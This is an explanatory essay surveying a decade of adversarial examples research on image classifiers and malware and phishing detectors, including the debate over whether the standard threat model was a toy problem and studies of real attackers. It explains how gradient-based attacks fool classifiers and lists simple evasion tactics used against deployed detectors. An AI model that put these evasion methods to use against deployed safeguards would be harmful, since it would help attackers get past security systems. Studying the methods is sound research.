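# Did adversarial examples research fail, or was the problem hard? How researchers judge the first decade

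## What adversarial examples are and what the research set out to do

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, usually in a way people do not notice. After more than ten years and thousands of papers on making image classifiers resist such inputs, an attacker who knows how a classifier works can still fool it. Researchers disagree about why. Some blame the choice of problem, others blame poor testing or the difficulty of the task, and some dispute that the work failed at all.

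Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking other people's defences, kept a list of papers on adversarial examples, covering both attacks and defences. It had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The university has continued the list with an automatic classifier, which had picked out another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. Yet *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Carlini co-wrote, describes robustness to small changes in an image as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

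### Two discoveries in 2013

Security researchers had been studying how spammers evade filters for about a decade when Biggio, Corona and colleagues published a general method for evading classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). The attacker starts with a malicious file and searches for a similar one that the classifier gives the lowest possible "malicious" score. The researchers tested this on detectors that identify malware in PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding one is easy, so they let the attacker only add keywords, up to a limit. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear classifier, which multiplies each count by a weight and sums the results. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had never seen the classifier and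 trained a substitute on 100 files.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while investigating what image networks learn. For a given picture and a wrong label they chose, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label. They found one for every picture they tried. In one set of examples, a well-known network classified every altered picture as an ostrich, and the average change was less than 2 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness.

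Random noise was far less effective than tailored changes. With noise so heavy that people could hardly read the handwritten digits, about half the answers were still correct, while tailored changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none correct. The tailored changes also carried over between networks, so an attacker may not need access to the target network. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the same data, made adversarial examples for one, and enlarged the changes somewhat. The other network then misclassified 43% of the examples, compared with about 3% for random noise of the same size.

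Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, treats the two discoveries as concurrent, with Biggio's group publishing first. He coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the second paper. He explains the timing by saying that until about 2013, classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures that hardly anyone was interested in a contrived mistake.

### How an attack works

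The usual illustration is a photograph of a tabby cat that a network labels guacamole. It comes from labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), and Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* includes the code.

A network uses millions of internal numbers, called weights, to turn an image into a probability for each label. The loss is a number that is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. To train the network, a computer calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates the gradient with respect to the input instead, to find how to change each pixel value to raise the loss or, as with the cat,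 to lower the loss for a label of the attacker's choice.

Athalye's cat picture consists of 268,203 numbers (299 by 299 pixels, with three colour values each). Each step of the attack changes all of them in the direction that makes "guacamole" more probable, then limits each value to within 2/255 of its original. After a hundred steps, the network gives guacamole a probability of about 99%, and the picture still looks the same. Carlini says in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that anyone who can train a model can attack it, because both jobs use the same procedure.

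Rotating the adversarial cat picture slightly makes the network classify it as a tabby again. To prevent this, the group optimised over many random transformations at once, and *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from many viewpoints.

### The standard game

Most of the literature studies one formal version of this attack. The attacker gets an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a classifier $f$, and must

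$$\text{find } d \text{ with } \|d\|_p \le \epsilon \text{ such that } f(x+d) \ne y.$$

The norm $\|d\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed, so researchers call these changes Lp-bounded perturbations. The size is the largest change to any single value when $p=\infty$, and the Euclidean length of $d$ when $p=2$.

The standard dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Researchers usually let the attacker change each number by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range. If every number changes by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the change is $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255$, or about 1.74, compared with a distance of about 55 between an all-black image and an all-white one.

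Why should so little be enough? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with arithmetic. Take a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, every move pushes the output the same way and the total shift is $\epsilon m n$. For CIFAR-10 that is about $96m$. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the output by something like $1.7m$. So the tailored change does over fifty times as much as noise of equal size, and the advantage grows with the number of inputs. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, and their evidence was that a one-step attack built on the assumption works:

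$$d = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ the weights. On handwritten digits, with a larger limit, this "fast gradient sign method" made one network err 89.4% of the time.

The norm limit lets researchers test models on altered images without hiring people to label each one, which would be slow and expensive. If the change is too small to change the true class, the original label still applies, and a computer can check the model's answer against it. Goodfellow said in 2018 that this made the norm-limited setup a tool for basic research, not a model of a real security problem. Others have pressed that objection much harder.

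### Defending, and measuring a defence

The obvious defence is to train on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues did so with their one-step attack, and the error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that on CIFAR-10, at the 8/255 limit, networks trained this way learned to handle the one-step attack and had no resistance to attacks that take several steps. They wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem instead:

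$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+d, y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximum, an attacker looks for the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimum, a defender chooses weights that keep the average loss low on the changed images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with seven small gradient steps per training image, clipped to the limit as in the cat attack. For a handful of test images, they also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points, and it kept ending at nearly the same loss. They took this as a sign that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of attacked ones correctly. With ordinary training, the same architecture got 95.2% of clean images right. They called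 the 45.8% "far from satisfactory" but still concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach."

A figure like 45.8% is the network's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried. It is an upper bound, because a stronger attack could only lower it. The same network scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

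That makes the choice of attack decisive. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The usual assumption is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the weights and any defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) justifies this with the principle, held by cryptographers since the 1880s, that one should assume the enemy knows the system. The test should also use an adaptive attack, which is designed against the particular defence, because an off-the-shelf attack may fail for reasons unrelated to security. This happened in the 2013 malware study, where neural networks looked far more robust than the other classifiers only because their scores were so flat in places that the attack had no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards files resembling harmless ones, the attack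 evaded the neural networks too. By 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) could call adaptive attacks "the de facto standard", though many published defences still failed against them.

A certified defence does not depend on attacks, because it comes with a proof that no perturbation under a stated size changes the output (in some cases the proof holds only with high probability). The idea dates from the first description of the problem, when Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that each layer of a network can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most some factor, and that the product of these factors limits how far any change can move the output. If the product is small enough, adversarial examples cannot exist. For the network they examined, the factors for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11. Their product is roughly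 790,000, so a guarantee based on it would cover only changes far too small to be useful to an attacker.

### Three aims, three meanings of failure

Carlini and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers' reason for studying robustness should determine how they test it. That reason also determines what would count as failure.

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand how networks generalise to pictures they have never seen. They asked how a network that generalises well could get confused by pictures indistinguishable from the ones it gets right. They guessed that adversarial examples are so rare that a random test almost never hits one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near practically every picture. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the classifier to a "Potemkin village", convincing on natural data but fake elsewhere. If the goal is to understand networks, it does not matter whether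 anyone would ever mount the attack, and a defence that collapses can still be informative. By that standard, the research would have failed if ten years of it had produced no good explanation, and Rando and colleagues do say that the field has struggled to understand fully why the vulnerability exists.

The PDF study had a different aim, securing deployed systems against people who gain from fooling them. The details of the threat model matter here. A malware author can make large changes as long as the malware still works, and probably cannot see the detector's weights. Even in 2019, Carlini and colleagues doubted that many attackers had a financial motive for the favourite example, tampering with road signs to fool self-driving cars. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could reach 100% without protecting a single malware detector, or stay at 46% while real attackers got in by other routes. On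 this aim, the field fails if it leaves deployed systems no harder to attack, and benchmark scores alone cannot establish that.

Another aim is to test how safe a system is in the worst case. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers may want to test against adversarial situations even if they expect no one to try to crash it. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker searches for failures directly, so if a strong attacker cannot find one, one is unlikely to happen by chance. But a successful attack is weak evidence of how often accidents will happen, because Szegedy's noise experiments show that networks can cope with large random changes and still fail on tiny chosen ones.

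This third aim is the most demanding because a single allowed input that causes failure is enough to defeat it, however good the average accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and also that people misread many of the images the network still gets wrong. Someone comparing machines with human vision could consider the problem mostly solved, but for someone who needs a guarantee, the network still fails on about a quarter of the images under attack. Carlini argues mainly from the worst case. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he grants that nobody is going to make a classifier mistake cats for guacamole, but he still counts over nine thousand papers and sees "very limited progress".

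"The field failed" therefore combines several claims that can be tested separately. The first is that researchers chose the wrong problem, which depends on what the standard game leaves out and on what attackers of deployed systems actually do. The second is that the work was done badly, which could be true even if the problem was well chosen, and which researchers can check by retesting published defences. The third is that the field made little progress, which can be judged from certified bounds and from benchmark scores, provided the attacks behind the scores were strong. The last is that the field could have got further, which depends on whether limits on data, computation or the task itself explain most of the shortfall.

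## The argument that the standard threat model was a toy problem

The most detailed case against the standard threat model, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), came partly from people who had helped to build that model. One of them, Goodfellow, had co-written the 2014 paper that turned the norm limit into a test. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed defence papers that claimed to make systems more secure. Well over fifty of these used the standard threat model, but the team could not find a real system whose attackers would have to follow its rules.

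They objected to papers that called tiny perturbations a serious security danger but said little about whose security was at stake. They argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for the sake of security should name at least one convincing situation in which those rules apply. They did not object to older research on spam filters and malware detectors, or to the study of small perturbations to learn how networks generalise.

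### What attackers have to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes, from most to least restricted, by what they are free to submit. Some must start from an input they did not choose, while others can pick one or create one from scratch. Attackers also differ in how much of the input they must preserve.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
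| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required message or payload | Spam, malware |
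| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirate has to start with a particular boxing match and get it past the filter, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border. The banned group can send whichever member is easiest to disguise. A spammer doesn't have to start from any existing image, and the paper reproduces image spam that somebody composed from scratch to get past a filter.

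For the first row, the paper found no convincing example of a product, service or system where the change had to be undetectable. Being hard to notice often helps, because it gives the attacker deniability or more time before anyone reacts. But an attacker who can't make an undetectable change can usually make a visible one or start from a different input, and the standard game forbids both.

The norm limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. People barely notice when a photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, but for most images the shift is large in any Lp norm. Two altered images can be the same Euclidean distance from the original even though one looks almost untouched and the other badly damaged. Raising the limit enough to allow the shift would also allow such damage.

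The order of play also matters. In the standard game, the defender commits to a model and the attacker then responds. In spam filtering, the two sides take turns, and a defender who moves second has a large advantage because any fixed attack procedure produces a distribution of inputs that the defender can sample and train on. Gilmer and colleagues suspected that some detectors that had failed as permanent defences might still have had some use in such a game. Few papers specified which order of play they assumed.

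### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Defence papers sometimes mentioned a real-world danger, most often a stop sign that an attacker alters so that self-driving cars fail to see it. Gilmer and colleagues asked what someone who wanted cars to crash would do. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model, in any light and from any angle. The car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway, because signs blow down and some junctions never had one.

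The other standard examples fare little better:

- Someone who wants to pass a checkpoint as another person could wear patterned glasses that fool the face-recognition system. A good prosthetic disguise would fool the guard as well.
- A driver who wants to avoid traffic tickets could make a number plate that the software misreads, but a wrong reading would only lead to a person reviewing the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate in photographs defeats the reviewer too.
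- A forger could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount. Once a bank teller compares the image with the transaction, the bank reverses it, so ordinary forgery may well last longer.
- Malware authors have no reason to start from a random file in the defender's training set or to keep their changes small by the defender's measure. They can rewrite or encrypt the whole program instead.

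This is armchair reasoning, and Gilmer and colleagues call their own scenarios sketches. The scenarios establish that easier attacks exist, but finding out whether attackers prefer them requires studies of deployed systems. Gilmer and colleagues also acknowledged that their 2018 search, which found nothing, could not rule out a case turning up later.

### The test-set attack

The cheapest attack leaves the image alone. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for the classifier to make one of its ordinary mistakes. If the classifier gets a share $e$ of natural inputs wrong, and the attacker's inputs are independent draws, the chance of at least one error in $n$ tries is

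$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

If a classifier has a 5% error rate, someone trying randomly chosen inputs has a 51% chance of finding a mistake within 14 tries and a 95% chance within 59. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a picture shows a hot dog, have looked for its mistakes for fun. The paper recreates some of the ones they posted on Twitter, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

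The attack is awkward for the defence literature because many defences raise the error rate on clean images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of clean images, compared with 4.8% for the same architecture with ordinary training. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one error needs 61 natural images against the undefended network and 23 against the defended one. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that anything that increases test error should be assumed to make a system less secure until someone shows otherwise.

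Tramèr (2019), in *Developments in Adversarial Machine Learning*, made the same point about a classifier with 99% accuracy. (The formula gives the attacker a 95% chance after 299 tries.) He called the standard game "expectimax" because the attacker picks the worst change to each image, but the score is the expected result over images drawn at random. Robust accuracy is therefore an average of worst cases, while an attacker who can choose the starting image needs only one on which the model is weak. Tramèr gave ad blocking as an exception, where this attack is not available.

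The test-set attack helps only an attacker who can benefit from any error the model makes. Someone pirating a boxing match gains nothing when a filter misclassifies other videos. The attacker must also be able to keep trying after failures, and a social network might ban someone after the first prohibited upload. But the threat of a ban offers no protection in the white-box setting that most defence papers assume, because an attacker with a copy of the model can try thousands of images in private and submit only the one that works.

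The paper includes Goodfellow's dissent from his co-authors on this point. He argued that security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method yields one predictable change per image, which fools most undefended models with very high probability. These changed images take up zero volume in the space of possible images, so measuring errors by volume would miss them, but an attacker can produce them on demand and often reuse them against other models. He proposed that designers estimate how often an attacker will be present and choose the model that does best on that mix of cases with and without an attacker.

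Figures from Mądry and colleagues allow such an estimate. Suppose that all errors are equally harmful and that the undefended network gets every attacked image wrong, which is the most favourable assumption for the defence. The defended network is 7.9 percentage points less accurate on clean images and 45.8 points more accurate on attacked ones, so it does less harm overall only if more than about 15% of inputs come from attackers who follow the standard rules. For another defence, a chart in the paper shows a break-even point of 7.1%. A service under constant attack might exceed either figure, but someone would have to measure its share of attacked inputs before claiming that the defence made it safer.

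### When a model ignores too much

The criticism so far is that the standard game is irrelevant to security. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues argued in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that training a model to win it can also make the model worse. The game is based on the assumption that no change within the limit alters what the picture shows. If the limit is too large, the model learns to ignore changes that should affect its answer.

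They tested this on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which networks had become robust to large perturbations. For each digit, their program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. One of them also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched images. With a limit of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones looked like the same new digit to at least 70% of the people who saw them.

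One of the networks they tested was certified, meaning its developers had proved that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move it off the correct label. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the people's labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images, it matched them 12% of the time, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's label stays the same, and the alterations had changed the correct label for many of these images.

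On the automatic alterations at the 0.4 limit that had changed the label people gave, an undefended network matched the new label 51% of the time, while five defended networks matched it between 8% and 27% of the time. Training against larger perturbations made the problem worse.

Choosing a better limit does not solve this in general. Someone can paste a pineapple over the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch with a change of Euclidean length 19, yet random noise of the same length is invisible. A model that resists every change of that size will still label the pineapple image a goldfinch, while one that resists only smaller changes has no protection against harmless changes of that size. A measure of distance that put every picture of a goldfinch closer to the original than any picture of something else would solve the problem. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure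 is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

The MNIST result is a warning about where the research was heading, but nobody in this exchange showed that the standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 was already too large. That limit is about 3% of the pixel range, compared with 40% in the MNIST experiment. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255, about three times the usual limit, can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and they expect the conflict to appear on harder tasks once networks become robust to larger changes. On MNIST, even networks trained at limits below 0.1 were more prone to the error than undefended ones, but the images that exposed this had changes of 0.3 or more.

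### Is robustness to small changes necessary anyway?

The best reply to Gilmer and colleagues accepts most of their argument. Real attackers can do far more than make small pixel changes, but an attacker allowed to crop, redraw or repaint an image is also allowed to change each pixel by 8/255. A model that fails against an attacker limited to small changes therefore also fails against one with more freedom, so Lp robustness is necessary for security, though not sufficient. On this view, researchers had good reason to keep working on the easier problem because they had not solved it.

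Robustness to small changes is necessary for security when three conditions hold: the attacker can make the changes, the changes leave the true label the same, and security requires that no attack of any kind succeeds. A photo-upload filter whose attackers know the model meets the first two, provided the limit on the size of the change is small. Malware detection meets the first only in part, because many small changes to a file's features would break the program. The 0.4 limit on MNIST fails the second, because changes within it can alter the true label, so a good classifier must not be robust to all of them.

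The third condition is the weakest, because few systems depend on the classifier alone. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a voice assistant can announce every command it receives, so that anyone in the room hears a hidden one. They also note that a phone can check the depth and heat of a face along with its picture. Such a system may be hard to fool even if its image classifier is not robust. A filter for known malware families can be worth having even if an expert could evade it, as long as the people it is meant to stop lack that expertise or would not find evasion worthwhile.

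Even if a system must do well in the standard game to be secure, doing better there helps only if it does not weaken the system too much in other ways. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images and can also reduce other kinds of robustness. Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that training against one type of perturbation sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to others, and they proved that a trade-off must exist in a simple statistical setting. A higher score in the standard game may therefore leave a real system better protected, worse protected or about the same.

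Carlini's case for the worst case does not need an attacker. His claim in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, that chance will not cause a failure which an adversary cannot, has an exact form. If no allowed change to an image causes an error, a random allowed change cannot cause one. Averaged over images, the error rate under random changes is at most the error rate under attack, or

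$$\text{error under random changes} \;\le\; 1-\text{true robust accuracy}.$$

The inequality is correct, but it gives only a weak bound at the robust accuracies reached so far. A network with 73.71% robust accuracy, the 2024 CIFAR-10 figure, has a worst-case error of at least 26%, so at best the inequality shows that random changes will cause errors no more than about a quarter of the time. Even that bound is not guaranteed, because the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The inequality also applies only to changes within the set that the adversary searched. Mud on a road sign, fog, or a cat photographed at an angle will usually change some pixels by far more than 8/255. Carlini's argument is a good reason to test systems with adversaries, especially adversaries that search the kinds of change a system will meet in use.

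His other reason for caring about cats and guacamole is stronger. He thinks the example points to something fundamental about machine-learning models. Although success in the standard game would prove little about security, the necessary-condition argument implies that failure rules out any worst-case guarantee that includes small pixel changes. Calling the game a toy therefore doesn't excuse the field's results in it, since a toy problem should, if anything, be easier.

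### A research puzzle

Olsson (2019), in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, distinguished two reasons for caring about adversarial examples: somebody might use them to do harm, and they are an unsolved research problem. She thought that experts were usually aware of the difference but that journalists and policy people often missed it.

The distinction answers the complaint about realism, because a puzzle does not need a plausible attacker. But it does not describe much of the literature that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed, in which researchers presented their defences as security work. If the aim is understanding, a new defence with a slightly higher score contributes little unless it also explains something. Carlini (2021) said bluntly in a set of slides that he did not care whether a defence was robust, only whether people learned something new from it. Gilmer and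 colleagues note that many of the papers that studied the phenomenon for its own sake did not measure robustness at all.

The critics still saw scientific value in the work. Gilmer and colleagues suggested that the field present its defences as contributions to machine learning instead of security, and said that errors found by an optimising adversary are still errors, worth removing where possible. They also said the fixed rules made it easy for others to build on earlier work. Goodfellow valued the norm-limited setup as basic research and added in a footnote that such work might later have consequences for security.

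Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the norm-limited game as a toy problem and had hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues tested that hope on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken under the standard rules. They left each digit and its immediate surroundings alone and let the attacker change the rest of the background freely, so that a person could still read the digit at a glance. The network's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a single line across each image at a random angle, without using the network's weights, and needed a median of six tries to find one that fooled it.

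## What studies of deployed systems show about real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues had reasoned that real attackers would find something easier than tiny pixel changes. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence in deployed systems. Their team included people from Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, so it had access to systems that academics rarely see from the inside. They found many people trying to evade machine learning systems, some successfully, but no clear sign that anyone was using methods from the research literature.

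### A classifier behind three other defences

Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture on Facebook, with a link that earns money when people click. In a typical research paper, one classifier examines the picture, and the spammer learns immediately whether it got through. At Facebook, a post has to get past four layers, the last of which is the classifier that examines content.

The first layer detects automation, such as scripts and bots. It blocks anyone who sends many test inputs in a short time, which is how an attacker without the model's weights would normally search for an adversarial example. The second layer checks whether the account is fake or stolen. The third compares the account's behaviour with that of ordinary users, including how fast it acts and whom it contacts. The deep-learning models that researchers usually attack, such as nudity detectors, classify the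 picture itself only after these checks.

A blocked spammer can't tell which layer of Facebook's defenses was responsible. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, require a CAPTCHA or do nothing for a while, and it may treat the same post differently the next time. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower posting limit.

A single spam post earns almost nothing, so spammers have to post in bulk, which exposes them to the first three layers regardless of what the image looks like. Someone who posts rarely and imitates a normal user is harder to catch. Apruzzese and colleagues say the behaviour layer can acceptably miss such people, because few spammers would find the effort worthwhile.

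This description of Facebook's design comes from a team that included a Meta employee, and it includes no figures for how much spam gets through. It shows that a spammer has to do more than fool the classifier, but not that the classifier is hard to fool. The first three layers also do little to stop a genuine user from posting one prohibited image by hand, so much more depends on the classifier when a single post can do serious harm.

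### Phishing pages that confused a detector

To find out how often attackers use adversarial examples, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures. In August 2022 the database held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then studied a security company that detects phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. Its detector uses several image classifiers and sends pages it is unsure about to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and flagged 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of these, looking for possible adversarial examples, and stopped after 4,600 pages, when they had 100 candidates. The other pages they viewed had confused the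 detector because they were unlike its training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

The tactics on the 100 pages were simple, and many pages used more than one:

- On 25 pages, the attacker had changed the style of the company's name.
- The logo was blurry on 23 pages, cropped on 20 and stretched on 11.
- Sixteen pages had no company name and 13 had no logo, while 12 had a different logo.
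- Six disguised the words around the login form, with spellings such as "Passwrd".

Several of these tactics stop software from reading text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers probably hadn't used gradient calculations to make the pages. They conceded that they couldn't prove this without asking the attackers.

The sampling also favours crude attacks, because analysts saw only the pages that the detector was unsure about. A successful gradient attack often makes a classifier confidently wrong, as it did with the altered cat, so analysts would never have seen a phishing page that the detector confidently passed as harmless. Looking at screenshots is also a poor way to find changes that people can't see. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and can confuse a commercial detector, but much weaker evidence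 that nobody uses anything more advanced.

The incident database has a similar gap. An attack that nobody notices produces no report, and companies seldom publish the ones they do notice.

### What it costs to evade a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained the records of a 2021 contest in which people tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The contestants couldn't see inside the detectors, but each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing. Four teams achieved all 70 evasions. The organisers ranked them by how many queries they had sent to the detectors:

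| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 42 |
| Second | 343 | 41 |
| Third | 608 | 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | 42 |

Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by the number of queries, and by that measure the winners' attack would have taken the least. But the winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky who finished on the last day, while one person working alone took third place in 12 days. The fourth team probably automated most of its work, so its thousands of queries may have taken little human effort. The winners say they had planned to build copies of the detectors, a standard research method that needs many queries, but gave up the idea when they saw how few queries their rivals had used, and relied on their knowledge of web-page code instead.

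Because the rules rewarded contestants for using few queries, the result doesn't show what attackers prefer when queries carry no penalty. The contestants were more like an attacker facing Facebook's first layer than one with their own copy of the detector.

A malware contest in 2020 had separate rounds for defenders and attackers. The winning defence, which included a layer designed to catch attackers who probe the detector repeatedly, stopped 77% of the malware submitted in the attack round. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their files past every detector by using a known technique, hiding the malicious program inside another one.

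Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, explained in a Twitter exchange in July 2022 why his team didn't make adversarial examples a priority. He said the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that could produce many different attacks with no shared feature for defenders to block, not calculating a single adversarial example. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale.

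Biggio, who had helped publish the 2013 study of PDF malware, replied that his group had never thought of bypassing a complete antivirus system. They wanted to show that some designs, such as deep learning on a file's raw bytes, were much less secure than others. Apruzzese and colleagues, who reproduced the exchange, thought both men had a point but were discussing different attackers. Berlin was worried about mass attacks, while many research papers are about subtler attackers. His bet provides little evidence about an attacker who needs to get one file into one company.

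### What researchers were testing meanwhile

The same team reviewed all 88 papers it could find on attacking or defending machine learning, out of about 1,550 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% used images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Four in five experimented on benchmarks instead of real systems, and 27% did not mention costs to the attacker or the defender.

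The review covered security conferences, where one would expect the most attention to real attackers. It left out machine-learning conferences, where Mądry and colleagues published their work on adversarial training, so its figures don't describe the whole field. Apruzzese and colleagues criticize what the papers leave out as a group, and stress that there is nothing wrong with any individual paper.

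Apruzzese and colleagues saw some improvement. More papers were modeling attackers with limited knowledge or a limited number of queries, and some of these attackers ignored the model altogether. In one study, researchers made self-driving cars stop for a "phantom", a flat image of a person. Apruzzese and colleagues consider this a correct response by the whole system, because its designers built it to prioritize human shapes. The attack caused no classification error, so no improvement in robust accuracy would have prevented it.

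### What practitioners report

Surveys cover more organisations than case studies, but they record only what people have noticed. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and two chose adversarial examples. None chose physical adversarial examples, possibly because none made cars or drones. One security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

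Those priorities are poor evidence of the actual risk, because only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Many of the analysts assumed that the standard software for building models was already secure against such attacks.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever got around their AI systems, and 24 said yes. Their descriptions were mostly of something else, such as data breaches and stolen computing power, or too vague to classify. Five described attacks on machine learning:

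- Job applicants had spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked.
- Two reports concerned image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people reporting them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.
- Workers hired to label training data feared that automation would replace them, and stalled or sabotaged the work.
- Someone had retrained systems to give false outputs, with no further details.

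The 139 survey participants reported three cases of evasion, two of which may have been accidents. Elsewhere in the survey, one participant described users who tried different comments on a site's spam and abuse filters and told others what got through. This evasion was clearly deliberate, but trial and error would have been enough to achieve it.

The low count is partly due to who took part. Fewer than three in ten participants said they knew anything about adversarial machine learning, and one person the researchers approached declined, citing confidentiality. Participants who had seen someone get around their systems were not significantly more concerned about any particular attack, but those who knew the research were.

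A later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners about who could access their models and data. Asking what outsiders could do, rather than what they had done, avoided the problem of unnoticed attacks. All six types of attack it considered, including evasion, were possible against some of these systems. But research tended to assume that attackers without access to the weights could make an impractical number of queries, and that poisoning attackers controlled too much of the training data. Grosse and colleagues still thought defences were necessary, because some published attacks need few queries.

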